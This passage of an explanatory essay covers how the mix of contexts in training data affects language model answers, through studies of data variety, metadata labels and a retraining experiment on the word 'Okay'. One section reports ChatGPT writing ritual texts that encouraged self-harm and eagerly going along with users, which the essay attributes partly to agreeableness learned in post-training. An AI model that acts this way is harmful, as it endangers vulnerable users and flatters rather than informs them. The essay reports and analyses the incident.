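Wang and colleagues also trained image generators on three or ten classes of photograph, such as kinds of animal or object, with 500 or 1,000 images per class. Joint training improved a standard image-quality score in all eight comparisons, by between 1% and 10%. The improvement was always larger when the classes were more similar. The published scores support the claim about the number of sources in only three of four comparisons. The exception was the comparison with 500 images per class and the more similar classes, where the improvement was 5.2% for three classes but 3.8% for ten.

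The model always received the image's class label, so it never had to infer which source was relevant. The researchers acknowledge that language models have no explicit label like this. Their result supports mixing contexts when the cue identifies the context perfectly, which a short prompt seldom does.

Another experiment examined the number of contexts more directly. In the talk *Rules for Understanding Language Models*, Saphra described a toy setting in which the number of different contexts a concept had appeared in mattered, not the number of times it had appeared. The underlying paper, *Attribute Diversity Determines the Systematicity Gap in VQA* (Berlot-Attwell, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023), tested models on questions about pictures of coloured blocks. The researchers removed one combination, such as "rubber cylinder", from the training pictures and questions, then compared accuracy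 on that combination with accuracy on familiar ones.

More training data raised accuracy on the missing combinations, but the gap still levelled off at 5 to 6 percentage points on average. More variety in training shrank the gap further. It levelled off at 7 to 14 points when training included only six possible combinations of the two properties, as with materials and shapes, but was usually close to zero with 16 or more. Colours offer more combinations than materials do, so the gap might have been smaller because colours were easier to learn. To check this, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues repeated the test using only colours and shapes, with 4, 8, 16 or 24 combinations in training, and again found a smaller gap with more variety.

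The talk's summary slightly overstates this result, because total frequency still affected accuracy on the missing combinations. The models were also small. The experiment shows that varied contexts help a model isolate a meaning that stays the same, as "cylinder" does whatever the object is made of, but it didn't include a word like "first" in "first floor", whose meaning changes with context.

Models also learn facts better from varied text. Allen-Zhu and Li note that when each biography always appears in the same sentences, models can memorise it but answer almost no questions about it. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) compared repeating a statement in two formats with training on restatements, questions and implications of the same fact. Repetition left a large accuracy gap on questions that required using the fact, and varied examples narrowed it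 to 3 to 4 percentage points. Both results concern varied wording, though, which can come from a single kind of source.

Saphra also described models trained on statements by artificial experts, each of whom knew part of a network of invented facts. A model did better with ten times as many experts who each knew a tenth as much, for the same total coverage. The added variety helped only if the experts mostly wrote about what they knew. It didn't help when they repeated the same misconceptions.

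### Giving a rare context more text

Changing the balance of training data can make a context easier to recognise but also more likely to appear where it isn't wanted. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) began with a tiny transformer that had to represent twelve patterns in four dimensions. Patterns from a source with little training data overlapped more with the others, but the overlap fell to about average as that source contributed more data.

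Li, Chen and colleagues then trained a series of one-billion-parameter models on the same amount of filtered web text, adding posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum with much abusive language, until they made up as much as 25% of the data. Simple classifiers recognised toxic text from the internal activations slightly more accurately in the model trained on the most 4chan text than in the one trained on none. Before any steering, the models also wrote more toxic text as the share of 4chan posts grew. But when the researchers adjusted the activations to steer the models away from toxicity, a model trained with a moderate share of 4chan text produced less toxic output than one trained with none.

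In the mixture formula, the extra posts raised the starting probability of the forum's style. They also seem to have helped the model tell that style from others. The net effect depended on whether anything steered the model away from the forum's style at the time of use.

Two studies suggest that no single distribution of training data is best for everything. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) found that an uneven distribution shortens an early plateau in learning, while an even one helps models learn facts faster afterwards. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (Azizian and Hasan, 2025) found that training on distributions in which extreme cases are relatively common helped models choose the right task when prompts differed from the training data, but made them less accurate on new examples, especially when data was scarce.

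The table shows which quantities the main experiments changed. An entry such as "rises with the ratio" means that the experiment didn't separate that quantity from another.

| Experiment | Total frequency | Number of contexts | Balance | Cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li, junk text | 100 to 1,000 exposures | Two kinds of biography | Fixed at 1 to 7 | With or without a special token |
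| Gu and colleagues | Changed by longer training | Fixed | Varied | Not varied |
| Zhang and colleagues | Rises with the ratio | Variety of cues rises with the ratio | 2:1 to 100:1 | Varied as a share of the prompt |
| Wang and colleagues, images | Rises with the number of classes | 3 or 10 classes | Equal | Label always given |
| Berlot-Attwell and colleagues | Varied separately | 4 to 24 combinations | Equal | Not varied |
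| Li, Chen and colleagues, 4chan | Rises with the share | Fixed | 0% to 25% | Not varied |

Variety helped most clearly where the contexts agreed, as when every restatement supported the same fact. The overshadowing experiment is the only one in the table that tested similar wording with conflicting answers, and there the common context did harm. Web text contains both agreement and conflict. British and American pages disagree about which floor is the first, but they agree that floors have rooms and windows. Removing the American pages might correct the model's floor numbering but make it worse at other questions about buildings.

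A decisive experiment would keep total frequency and balance fixed and vary the number of conflicting contexts and the strength of the cues separately. None of these experiments did that with ordinary web text.

### Do larger models separate contexts better?

Larger models have more capacity for rare contexts. The threshold formula predicts this, and Gu and colleagues found supporting evidence in the released Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families. They used Wikipedia page views to approximate how often a fact appears in training text, and found that larger models could generally answer questions about less popular subjects than smaller models could.

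Languages provide a similar case. *ATLAS* (2025) studied multilingual models with up to 8 billion parameters and found that adding languages lowers performance for a given amount of computing. Making the model larger offset this drop better than training on more tokens did. Training on one language also improved performance in others, especially those with the same script or family, but the benefit was often greater in one direction than the other.

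A larger model doesn't divide its extra capacity proportionally among contexts. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) trained models of different sizes on a fixed mixture of mathematical and factual text, and found that the share of capacity used for each changed with model size. A mixture that suits a small model may therefore not suit a large one.

In a 2025 comparison, Zhang and colleagues found that the relative error rate from overshadowing rose with model size, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters. They suggest that larger models compress information more aggressively, merging rare statements into common ones. An earlier paper, *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024), reported the same trend in existing models given further training. But the 2025 comparison included several model families,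 so size wasn't the only difference between the models, and its artificial training set was tiny compared with a normal corpus.

The two sets of results are compatible, because a model can be large enough to store a rare fact and still miss the cue that makes it relevant. In the earlier experiments, larger models were also barely better at resisting irrelevant statements and borrowed sentence patterns. Size therefore seems to help more with learning rare contexts than with choosing between contexts, at least in models of up to 70 billion parameters.

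## How can a mismatch be traced to training data?

In most experiments on mixtures, researchers knew what was in the training data, but someone who gets a strange answer from a commercial chatbot usually has only the answer to work from.

The Atlantic's *ChatGPT Gave Instructions for Murder, Self-Mutilation, and Devil Worship* (2025) describes such a case. A man had been watching a show that mentioned Molech, a Canaanite god linked to child sacrifice, and asked ChatGPT for background. The answers alarmed him, so he tipped off the magazine. Three of its staff then had similar conversations in separate chats. They began with harmless questions about Molech, but ChatGPT later acted as a spiritual guide and wrote ritual texts that encouraged self-harm.

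WIRED then argued that much of the wording came from Warhammer 40,000, a tabletop war game with a large body of fiction. *Molech*, an entry in Lexicanum, an online encyclopaedia of the game, describes a fictional planet that was the site of a major battle. If WIRED is right, people who asked about an ancient god got a mismatched response containing text suited to a war game.

The shared name is weak evidence, though, because Moloch, the more common spelling, is also the name of a fallen angel in Milton's *Paradise Lost*, an archdevil in Dungeons & Dragons and a demon in *Buffy the Vampire Slayer*. The Atlantic presumed that the training text included material about demonic rituals. One of the rituals was titled "The Gate of the Devourer", which would suit a war game, a horror story or an occult website equally well. OpenAI hasn't published ChatGPT's training corpus, so the attribution to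 Warhammer is based on matching phrases.

Observers explained another user's ChatGPT screenshots in a similar way. Futurism reports that the screenshots resembled the work of the SCP Foundation, a fan fiction community whose horror stories imitate the files of a paranormal research group. Jeremy Howard, a digital fellow at Stanford, said that when a prompt is written in a style with plenty of training data, the model will answer in the same style. The newsletter Garbage Day concluded that the user had started an SCP role-play by accident. The mixture formula predicts this kind of effect, but here too the evidence is only that the output resembles the suspected source.

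### Other explanations for the same answer

The simplest alternative explanation is that the prompt left the context open. The man who contacted the magazine had asked ChatGPT to create a ritual offering, which could be a request for history, fiction or a real practice. As with the pandas version number, one can test this by adding the missing detail, such as "I'm writing an essay on Canaanite religion", and seeing whether the answer becomes appropriate. Overlapping training text may still play a part when the prompt is ambiguous, because the model had to learn the unwanted context somewhere.

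Agreeableness is a stronger alternative explanation. Post-training rewards answers that people like, which can teach a model to go along with whatever the user seems to want. Landymore's *ChatGPT Caught Encouraging Bloody Ritual for Molech, Demon of Child Sacrifice* attributes ChatGPT's responses to a disposition to please combined with vast training data. When one of the journalists remarked that ChatGPT would make a good cult leader, it offered her another ritual.

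One can test for agreeableness by changing the user's attitude from keen to doubtful while keeping the subject fixed, then keeping the attitude and changing the subject to one with no ritual fiction, such as medieval drainage. If the encouragement follows the user's attitude across both subjects, agreeableness explains it, but it wouldn't explain the vocabulary. A model could keep going because it is agreeable and sound like a war game because of its training text, so the encouragement and the vocabulary need separate tests. Running the same prompt on a base model, where one is available, also helps because it hasn't been through post-training.

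Random sampling can produce an odd answer once and never again. For instance, GPT-4o gave the outdated height of Mount Bartle Frere in only six of 500 attempts. Repeating the identical prompt in fresh chats gives an estimate of how often an answer appears. If an answer has a 1.5% chance of appearing, 200 attempts will produce it at least once about 95% of the time, so 200 attempts without it suggest that its rate is below 1.5%.

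The Molech answers are unlikely to be due to chance alone. If each conversation had a 1% chance of producing such an answer, the odds of three people all getting one on their first attempt would be one in a million. The Atlantic also reports that its staff could repeatedly get these answers from both the free and paid versions. But it doesn't report how many conversations stayed harmless, and people looking for a result can steer a long conversation towards it.

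The wording could also have come from a web page the chatbot found while answering. 80 Level's *Tests Show That ChatGPT Uses Elon Musk's AI Encyclopedia as Source* describes tests by the Guardian in which GPT-5.2 cited Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopaedia, nine times in response to more than a dozen questions. Repeating the prompt with web search off would show whether the answer depended on a search. If the wording disappears, the next step is to look for it in the pages the search returned.

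### Paired prompts

Several of these tests compare two prompts that differ in one cue. The Atlantic reported a similar comparison. When the journalist asked directly for instructions on self-harm, ChatGPT gave her details of a crisis hotline. The comparison is informative, but the direct question differed from the Molech conversations in subject, tone and length, so it can't show which difference changed the response.

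A tighter test would start with "Tell me about the god Molech" and replace only the name with an invented one, such as Velgor. It would then repeat both prompts with "in ancient Canaan" added. People who don't know which prompt produced each answer would mark the answers that contain vocabulary from the game.

Suppose researchers find game vocabulary in 30% of answers about Molech and 2% of answers about Velgor. When the prompt includes "ancient Canaan", the figures fall to 3% and 1%. The name Molech raises the rate by 28 percentage points without the setting, but by only 2 with it. These hypothetical results would show that the name triggers the game vocabulary and that the model can use a historical cue to suppress it.

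Paired prompts can prove that a cue changes a model's answers, but not where the model learned the association. "Molech", for example, might lead to the same words through game fiction, occult websites or both. The koala prompts of Gonen and colleagues have the same limit. Commercial chatbots are also hard to test because the company can replace the model at any time, and nobody outside can then rerun the original conversation. Downloaded open models avoid this problem because they stay the same.

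### Searching the corpus and estimating influence

If a model's training corpus is open, researchers can search it for the text behind a mismatched response. Infini-gram is a search engine that counts exact sequences of words in very large corpora. OLMoTrace builds on it to find passages in the training data of Olmo models that match parts of an answer word for word. A match can prove that a phrase was available for the model to learn and show which sites it came from. Failing to find a phrase doesn't rule out the training data as its source, because the model may have combined several passages or reworded one.

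A matching phrase is useful evidence only if it is much more common in one context than in others. Suppose a phrase occurs on 40 of every 10,000 pages about the game and on 2 of every 10,000 about the occult. If the model's answers reflect these rates, finding the phrase in an answer multiplies the odds that it came from the game pages by 20. But if the corpus has 20 times as many pages about the occult, the two sources are equally likely. A few matching phrases quoted from a closed model aren't enough for this calculation, because the rates and page counts are missing.

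Influence estimates try to measure how much a document contributed, even when it shares no wording with the answer. The basic idea takes a few lines of calculus. Let ℓ(d) be the model's loss on a training document d, and ∇ℓ(d) its gradient, which describes how the loss changes as each weight changes. A small training step on d, with step size η, changes the weights by

Δw = −η ∇ℓ(d).

The resulting change in the loss on an answer a is approximately

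∇ℓ(a) · Δw = −η ∇ℓ(a) · ∇ℓ(d).

If the two gradients point in similar directions, the step on d lowers the loss on a, making the answer more probable. More elaborate methods also account for how changes in the weights interact. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) mentions earlier work that used influence estimates to link a model's mathematical reasoning to documents demonstrating relevant solution strategies. A search for exact phrases could easily miss such documents.

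The score is still an estimate of what a small change to the training data would do. If a thousand forum posts recommend milk as a treatment for poisoning, each may get a low score because removing any one of them would barely affect the model, even though removing them all could change the answer completely. Finding out requires retraining the model without them.

### Retraining on altered data

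Wang and colleagues did this kind of experiment with the word "Okay". They had first observed that the base version of Olmo-3-7B solved 42% of the problems in MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, but 78% when they began its response with a full stop, a blank line and "Okay" and let the model write the rest. A version trained with reinforcement learning solved 75%.

Olmo's mid-training data, used between pretraining and post-training, includes 148,607 synthetic reasoning traces, which are step-by-step solutions with pauses to check for mistakes. About 83% of these traces open with "Okay", so the word indicates this kind of document, though it gives no hint about how to solve a maths problem.

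To test whether this association caused the improvement, the researchers repeated mid-training with three versions of the same 10-billion-token dataset. The first was unchanged. In the second, they replaced every "okay" with "chicken". In the third, they made the same replacement and also changed the label "Question:" to "Okay," at the start of paragraphs in a set of short question-and-answer documents. All three runs started from the same checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) and used the same data order and random seed. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500 after each run.

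| Opening word supplied | Unchanged data | "Okay" renamed "chicken" | Renamed, with "Okay" reused for questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8% | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| Okay | 31.9% | 38.3% | 0.2% |
| Chicken | 2.4% | 37.2% | 40.1% |
| Hmm | 30.4% | 37.5% | 40.2% |
| Alright | 30.9% | 37.8% | 40.1% |

With the unchanged data, the model wrote about chickens after the word "Chicken". Asked to factor ab + 5b + 2a + 10, it instead invented a problem about nuggets sold in sets of 6, 9 or 12 and answered 18. After the renaming, it followed "Chicken" with a comma and solved the given problem, so the edit had given an arbitrary word the effect of "Okay".

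The third dataset produced the clearest mismatched response. On the same factoring problem, the model continued "Okay" with a question about the first step in solving 2x + 3 = 5x − 4, then answered that question. This would be a normal continuation in a question-and-answer document, but it ignored the user's problem. The second and third runs differed only in the reuse of "Okay" as a label, and accuracy after that word fell from 38.3% to 0.2%. Accuracy after the other openings didn't fall, so the change hadn't damaged the model's general mathematical ability.

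Removing a word from the data had much less effect than reusing it. After the renaming, "Okay" still worked as well as "Chicken" when the researchers supplied it, although the probability of the model producing it in that position by itself fell from 0.15 to about 0.0000005. Wang and colleagues found that "Okay" already improved accuracy before mid-training, which may explain why its effect survived. If an error persists after researchers delete suspect text from a late stage of training, that text could still be a cause, because the model may have learned the same association earlier.

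Counting matches can miss an effective opening word. "Hmm" begins only 13 of the 148,607 traces, yet it worked about as well as "Okay". A search for the most common opening words would have found "Okay" and "Alright" but given little reason to suspect "Hmm".

### How far did the association spread?

After the renaming, the model could still use "chicken" in the ordinary way. It continued "She roasted the chicken" with "and made a salad", and it completed "A chicken is a" with "bird". But at the start of a paragraph, and in about half the tests at the start of a sentence, the model treated "Chicken" as if it were "Okay". For example, it continued "Dinner was almost ready. Chicken" with a comma and a remark about fetching a coat.

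The researchers had renamed "okay" everywhere, including in dialogue, so that sentence isn't evidence of an association spreading where it shouldn't. A better example comes from the third dataset. Given "The recipe is simple." and a new paragraph starting with "Okay", the model wrote a question about the first step in the recipe, then answered that it was to preheat something. The question-and-answer pattern had carried over from documents in that format to a sentence about cooking. The ordinary-use test covered only 20 handwritten beginnings for each of four positions, so it can't show how often this would happen in real text.

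When the researchers repeated the experiment with SmolLM3-3B, after raising reasoning traces to 10% of the data, the surrounding text more clearly determined which association "Okay" brought up. In the version that reused "Okay" for questions, the model solved only 2.4% of problems when the word followed a blank line, but 25.0% when it followed the special marker that opens a reasoning trace in SmolLM3's training data.

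When traces made up 0.55% of the tokens, SmolLM3's usual share, changing only 1,495 occurrences of "Okay" to "Chicken" in a dataset of about 1.7 million documents raised accuracy after "Chicken" from 1.1% to 11.7%. In the version with more traces, the same kind of edit raised it from 1.4% to 25.8%.

Wang and colleagues also took vectors from inside Olmo as it answered and compared them with vectors from its training documents. The opening "Okay" moved the answers closer to reasoning traces, and "Answer" moved them closer to short question-and-answer documents. "Problem" also moved them towards a group of documents about reasoning, but accuracy was only 6.3%. In one such response, the model restated the task and listed steps but never calculated the answer. Similarity inside the model can therefore suggest a source, but it doesn't establish that the model has learned what the source demonstrates.

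The retraining results are strong evidence that associations with kinds of document can cause mismatched responses, at least in models of this size. Renaming "Alright" to "Duck" produced the same pattern. In a run on the full 100 billion tokens of mid-training data, renaming "okay" raised accuracy after "Chicken" to 76.9%, compared with 18.2% for an unedited model.

Accuracy with no supplied opening also rose after the edits, from 13.8% to 23.3% and 26.7%, and the cause is unclear. Reasoning traces are unusually uniform, and ordinary web documents rarely share an opening word so consistently. The researchers note that this may make the effect especially strong in Olmo and SmolLM3. Llama-3.1-8B didn't respond to any of the openings they tried.

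Researchers could test the Warhammer explanation with a similar experiment by renaming the planet in an open corpus, retraining a model and asking it about both Molech and the new name. If the game vocabulary appeared in answers about the new name instead of Molech, this would prove that the game text caused the mismatch in that model. The game text would still be only a plausible cause in ChatGPT, because confirming it would require running the experiment with OpenAI's own data and models.

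### Does post-training fix the context?

An assistant is supposed to treat every prompt as a user's request, so post-training might solve the problem by training the model to assume that one context permanently.

The reinforcement learning results partly support this idea. Wang and colleagues trained Olmo-3-7B on maths problems with rewards for correct answers, and the probability of the "Okay" opening rose from 14% to 65%. The model's predictions changed most at the first two tokens of a response. After that, they stayed close to what the base model would predict from the same preceding text, so much of the training seems to have taught the model which kind of document to begin. Choosing the right kind helped a great deal, as it did when post-training taught the Command models to reply in the user's language.

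But the other kinds of document remained available. In another test, one version of Olmo wrote the opening of each response, up to two tokens after the first blank line, and the other version finished it.

| Opening written by | Rest written by | Accuracy on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Base model | 41.7% |
| Base model | Trained model | 43.7% |
| Trained model | Base model | 77.7% |
| Trained model | Trained model | 75.1% |

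After a typical base-model opening, the trained model did little better than the base model, so nearly all the benefit of the training depended on starting with the right opening. In the same paper, different openings also changed how a base model responded to safety-related requests.

This may explain the contrast in the Molech case. A direct question about self-harm resembles the requests that developers prepare a model for, and ChatGPT responded with a hotline. A long conversation in ritual language contains many cues to a different kind of text, which may outweigh the behaviour learned in post-training. This is conjecture, since the Olmo experiment concerned maths and a model with no other post-training. Wang and colleagues caution that the longer post-training of ordinary assistants may add abilities that changing the opening can't produce.

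Post-training can also make mismatches more common. Gonen and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models leaked more than their base models. Llama 3's post-training greatly increased how often it replied in the wrong language.

Post-training can make a model respond consistently as an assistant, but even perfect consistency wouldn't supply details about the user, such as their country or installed version of pandas. Those have to come from the conversation.

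## Does labelling documents with their source help?

Developers usually know which website each training document came from. In metadata conditioning, they put a label, such as the site's web address, before each document during pretraining. The label gives the model context that it would otherwise have to infer from the document's text.

A user or developer could reduce mismatched responses by putting a label in the prompt to specify the context they want. Training with labels might also teach the model to distinguish contexts better, even when the prompt has no label. Most studies test neither effect directly, because they report scores on general tests of knowledge and reasoning instead of counting mismatched responses.

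### From control codes to web addresses

In 2019, Keskar and colleagues trained a language model called CTRL on documents that started with control codes for details such as the source website or Reddit discussion board. Users could then request a kind of text by starting a prompt with one of the codes.

In 2023, Korbak and colleagues labelled training text by quality instead of source. An automatic scorer rated each segment, and they put a good or bad marker in front of it. According to *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026), this could reduce undesirable output, even when prompts tried to provoke it, while the model still did well on other tasks.

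In Allen-Zhu and Li's junk-text experiment, adding a special token recovered most of the lost knowledge, which suggested that labels could also help a model learn. They compared the token to a web address on a real document. But the experiment used only two sources of text, both artificial, as Gao and colleagues point out. It therefore couldn't show whether addresses would help with text from a vast number of sites.

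### Labels followed by a cooldown

Gao and colleagues tested web addresses as labels on real web text. The training text for a Wikipedia article begins with "URL: en.wikipedia.org", then a blank line, then the article. The model receives the label as input, but the loss covers only the document, so the model isn't trained to predict labels. In early tests, including the labels in the loss made results slightly worse.

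The first 90% of training uses labelled documents. In the last 10%, called the cooldown, the model trains on documents without labels so that it also works when a prompt has no address. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, continues on its planned schedule.

The main experiment trained models with 1.6 billion parameters on DCLM, a filtered web corpus. The table gives average scores on ten multiple-choice tests of knowledge, common sense and reasoning. Each question followed five worked examples, and no prompt included a web address.

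| Training text | Tokens | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled | 160 billion | 55.7 |
| Unlabelled | 240 billion | 56.7 |
| Labelled, then a cooldown | 160 billion | 56.7 |
| 90% labelled and 10% unlabelled, mixed throughout | 160 billion | 56.4 |
| Labelled only | 160 billion | 50.3 |

The model trained with labels and a cooldown did as well as one trained on 50% more text without labels, but when the cooldown was left out, it did much worse than a model trained without labels. A cooldown of 20% worked about as well as one of 10%, but at 30% the average score fell to 56.2.

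A gain of one point is small, and each figure comes from a single run. To estimate how much scores vary by chance, Gao and colleagues repeated the last 10% of ordinary training on three different sets of documents. The average score varied by only about 0.1, but the three models shared the first 90% of their training, so complete runs could differ more.

Half of the gain also came from one of the ten tests, OpenBookQA, where the labelled model scored 51.2 and the unlabelled one 46.0. The unlabelled model had scored 50.2 on it less than a third of the way through training, so the final difference may partly reflect an unstable test. The better evidence is that labels raised the average in all six comparisons, by 0.2 to 1.1 points, across four model sizes and three corpora.

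Labels didn't make the model better at predicting unlabelled web text. The model trained with labels had a perplexity of 13.3, compared with 13.2 for ordinary training. Gao and colleagues didn't post-train their models, so it is unknown whether the gain would persist in an assistant.

### Why do random labels work?

An address such as en.wikipedia.org could help because the model has learned associations with the word "Wikipedia". To test this, Gao and colleagues replaced every address with a random string, using the same string for all documents from the same site. The average score was again 56.7. The benefit must therefore have come from indicating which documents came from the same site.

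Labels that grouped documents less precisely helped less. Using only the ending of the address, such as "org", gave 56.2. Keeping the most common 0.2% of addresses and marking the rest as unknown gave 56.4. Short descriptions written by a language model, such as "technology leader biography", gave 56.6, but producing them took about as much computing as pretraining.

Gao and colleagues offered two possible explanations but tested neither. The model may learn which groups contain useful text and learn more from those, or it may organise what it learns by group, regardless of quality.

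An experiment on source reliability shows that the first explanation is at least possible. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023), Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained a language model further in two stages. In the first stage, each statement had a tag marking its source as reliable or unreliable, and the statements from the reliable source helped predict other training examples. In the second stage, the model learned more from new statements with the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically significant, and arose from ordinary next-token prediction.

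A tag can therefore affect both how much a model learns from a document and what it writes later. But a reliable source can still be wrong for the question. A game's wiki may be accurate about milk and poison in the game, so a reliability tag would not stop the model from repeating that advice to a parent asking about a real poisoning. Preventing this mismatch requires a label that identifies the setting a document describes.

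### Do labels need to be precise?

Two studies from the same laboratory seem to disagree about which labels help. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025) found that only web addresses sped up training, while labels for quality or for topic and format made no clear difference. *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) found that quality and topic labels did help if they were precise enough.

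Both studies trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages. Labels appeared in 90% of the text throughout training, and the other 10% had an empty label. The table gives average scores on nine tests, using prompts with five worked examples and, again, no label.

| Label in training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7 |
| Full web address | 47.7 |
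| Quality score, rounded to 3, 4 or 5 | 46.6 |
| Quality score, to one decimal place | 47.3 |
| Topic and format, from 576 combinations | 46.7 |
| Topic and format, in a language model's own words | 47.3 |
| The same five tokens on every document | 47.1 |

The quality scores are the clearest test of precision, because both versions came from the same classifier and differed only in rounding. The model trained with the more precise scores did 0.7 points better than the one trained with the coarser scores. It also matched the ordinary model's final result after 60 billion tokens instead of 100 billion. The topic labels are a less clear test because they differed in how they were made as well as in precision. Classifiers chose the broad labels from fixed lists, while a language model wrote the precise ones freely.

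Differences in how precise the labels were would explain most of the disagreement. The earlier study tested only broad labels, so the later results don't contradict it. The descriptions that helped in Gao and colleagues' experiment were also worded by a language model.

But the evidence for precise labels has weaknesses. The broad labels have identical scores in the two papers on all nine tests, so the later paper seems to reuse the earlier runs. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues averaged three runs only for settings that beat ordinary training, so they would not have rerun a broad label that did badly by chance.

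The last row of the table is a bigger problem for this explanation. Adding the same five tokens to every document gives the model no information about a document's source, quality or topic, yet it produced two thirds of the gain from adding a precise quality score. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues found that the model's attention to these tokens varied with the document's quality, so the model may have used them to store its own estimate of that quality.

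More information in the label didn't always help. Combining the address with the precise quality score put the model ahead early in training, but by the end it did no better than a model trained without labels. When the label came after the document, the rounded quality score did better than the precise one, averaging 47.1 against 46.8. Precision therefore seems to matter for some labels placed before a document, but not in general.

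Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi also failed to reproduce the benefit of a cooldown. In their runs, training with addresses and then a cooldown scored 46.7, the same as ordinary training, while mixing in the unlabelled text throughout scored 47.8. They suggest that different data, models or testing software could explain the discrepancy. The cooldown did slightly better than mixing in the earlier experiment, so it is unclear which schedule is better.

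Some developers of large models already use labels. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on an open model with 11 billion active parameters, describes starting each document with labels for its type, language, domain and source. The developers first included the labels in the loss and later excluded them because they hypothesised that the model had by then learned to use them. Since a label comes before the document's text, the model has little to predict it from. Including it in the loss therefore mainly teaches the model how common each source is, and gives it little practice at recognising a source from its text.

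### What happens when the label is missing?

Training with web addresses helped less when prompts were short. In the study by Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, a model trained with addresses scored 1.1 points higher than the ordinary model when each question came with five worked examples, but only 0.2 points higher without examples.

Higuchi and colleagues examined this weakness with artificial text in which they knew the context of every sequence. They generated each sequence with a grammar, a set of rules that expands a starting symbol, step by step, into a long string. The expansion took five rounds, and each round used one of two sets of rules, so there were 2⁵, or 32, possible grammars.

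The label gave the generator's rules for none, one, three or all five of the rounds. Half the training strings had this label, and the other half had blank tokens in its place. In the main test, a model received blanks and the first few tokens of a string, then had to complete the string. The table gives the share of completed strings that followed the rules.

| Rounds given in the label | 5-token prompt | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
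|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| One | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Three | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| All five | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.82 |

With five-token prompts, the model trained on full labels failed every time, while the one trained without labels succeeded 81% of the time. With 25-token prompts, the two models succeeded about equally often.

To explain this, Higuchi and colleagues apply the mixture formula with the missing label j as the context. The model has to infer the label from the prompt, p(j|x), and then continue the text as that label requires, p(y|x,j). A labelled training string gives practice only in the second step because the label gives the grammar, so the model learns to infer the grammar only from the unlabelled half of the data.

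The researchers checked this by training simple classifiers to identify the grammar from a model's internal activations. After five tokens, the classifiers did no better than chance for models trained with labels for three or five rounds, but did better for the model trained without labels. The difference had largely disappeared by 50 to 100 tokens.

The first-floor example shows how better knowledge of each context can still lead to worse answers. Suppose a model trained without labels uses the cues fully but, even when it knows the country, gives that country's meaning of "first floor" only 90% of the time and the other country's meaning otherwise. A model trained with labels always gives the right meaning for a known country, but it has had less practice at inferring the country, so each cue multiplies the odds by only the square root of 15. These are the invented models' probabilities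 of giving a British user the right answer:

| British cues in the prompt | Trained without labels | Trained with labels |
|---|---|---|
| One | 73% | 49% |
| Two | 89% | 79% |
| Three | 90% | 94% |

The labelled model does better only when the prompt has enough cues to make up for its weaker inference. This also suggests why the cooldown mattered so much in the web-address experiment. During the first 90% of training, every document had a label, so the model was not trained to continue a document without one.

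The grammar score doesn't measure mismatches. A completed string counted as correct if it followed the combined rules of all 32 grammars, so a string that mixed two grammars could pass. Full labels never clearly improved the score, even with long prompts. The gains came from labels that gave only one or three of the rounds.

The fall to zero may exaggerate the difference between the models. Their average loss on unlabelled text was almost identical, even at the fifth token. With a one-token prompt, the models trained on one-round labels scored 0.20 on average with a standard deviation of 0.40, as five runs would if one scored 1 and the others 0. Such all-or-nothing results suggest that each model kept writing the same continuation. A slight change in probabilities could then have turned success into failure for every string.

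Ordinary text may also be easier than these grammars, which all use the same symbols. Kleutgens, Tec and colleagues studied text diffusion models, which start with hidden tokens and gradually fill them in, in *Ambient Discrete Diffusion* (2026). A classifier could tell two kinds of text apart until almost every token was hidden, because a single word typical of one kind could be enough. A short prompt can therefore work well if it contains a word such as "respawn", but "How do I cure poison?" contains no such word.

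Putting the label after the document might give a model more practice at inferring the label. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues tried this and kept the label in the loss, so the model had to predict it from the text. With topic and format labels that a language model wrote in its own words, the average score rose from 46.7 to 47.3. But the model could read a long stretch of text before predicting the label, which is much easier than inferring it from one short question.

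### Steering with a label

When the prompt includes a label, the model doesn't have to infer the source. Gao and colleagues tested this on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday multiple-choice questions, without giving worked examples. The model they trained with labels scored 54.7 with no web address in the prompt, 60.9 with www.factmonster.com, a trivia site, and 53.6 with an address from 4chan, the anonymous forum. The model had the same knowledge in all three cases, so the address changed how well it used that knowledge. The effect remained after the cooldown.

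Labels had less effect when worked examples were also present. The researchers invented a suitable web address for each of the ten tests, such as www.factquizmaster.com. With five examples, adding these addresses raised the average score of the model trained with labels only from 56.7 to 57.2. The examples may already have shown what kind of answer was needed. The same addresses raised the average by just 0.1 for the model trained without labels.

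Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi strengthened the influence of labels further. At each step, their method calculates the model's logits with and without the label, then extends the difference:

guided logit = logit without label + γ × (logit with label − logit without label).

The label has no effect when γ is 0, its normal effect when γ is 1, and a stronger effect when γ is higher. If the label "British" normally multiplies the odds of the British answer by 15, setting γ to 2 multiplies them by 15², or 225.

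Topic and format labels worked well for this purpose, even though the broad versions hadn't sped up training. GPT-4o rated continuations of health prompts out of 10. The labelled model averaged 8.01 without a label, 8.26 with the label "Topic: Health, Format: Knowledge Article", and 9.07 with the label and guidance at γ = 1.5. Guidance with the same label didn't help a model trained without labels, whose average went from 7.75 to 7.66. The ratings depend on another model's judgement, and the continuations were only 64 tokens long.

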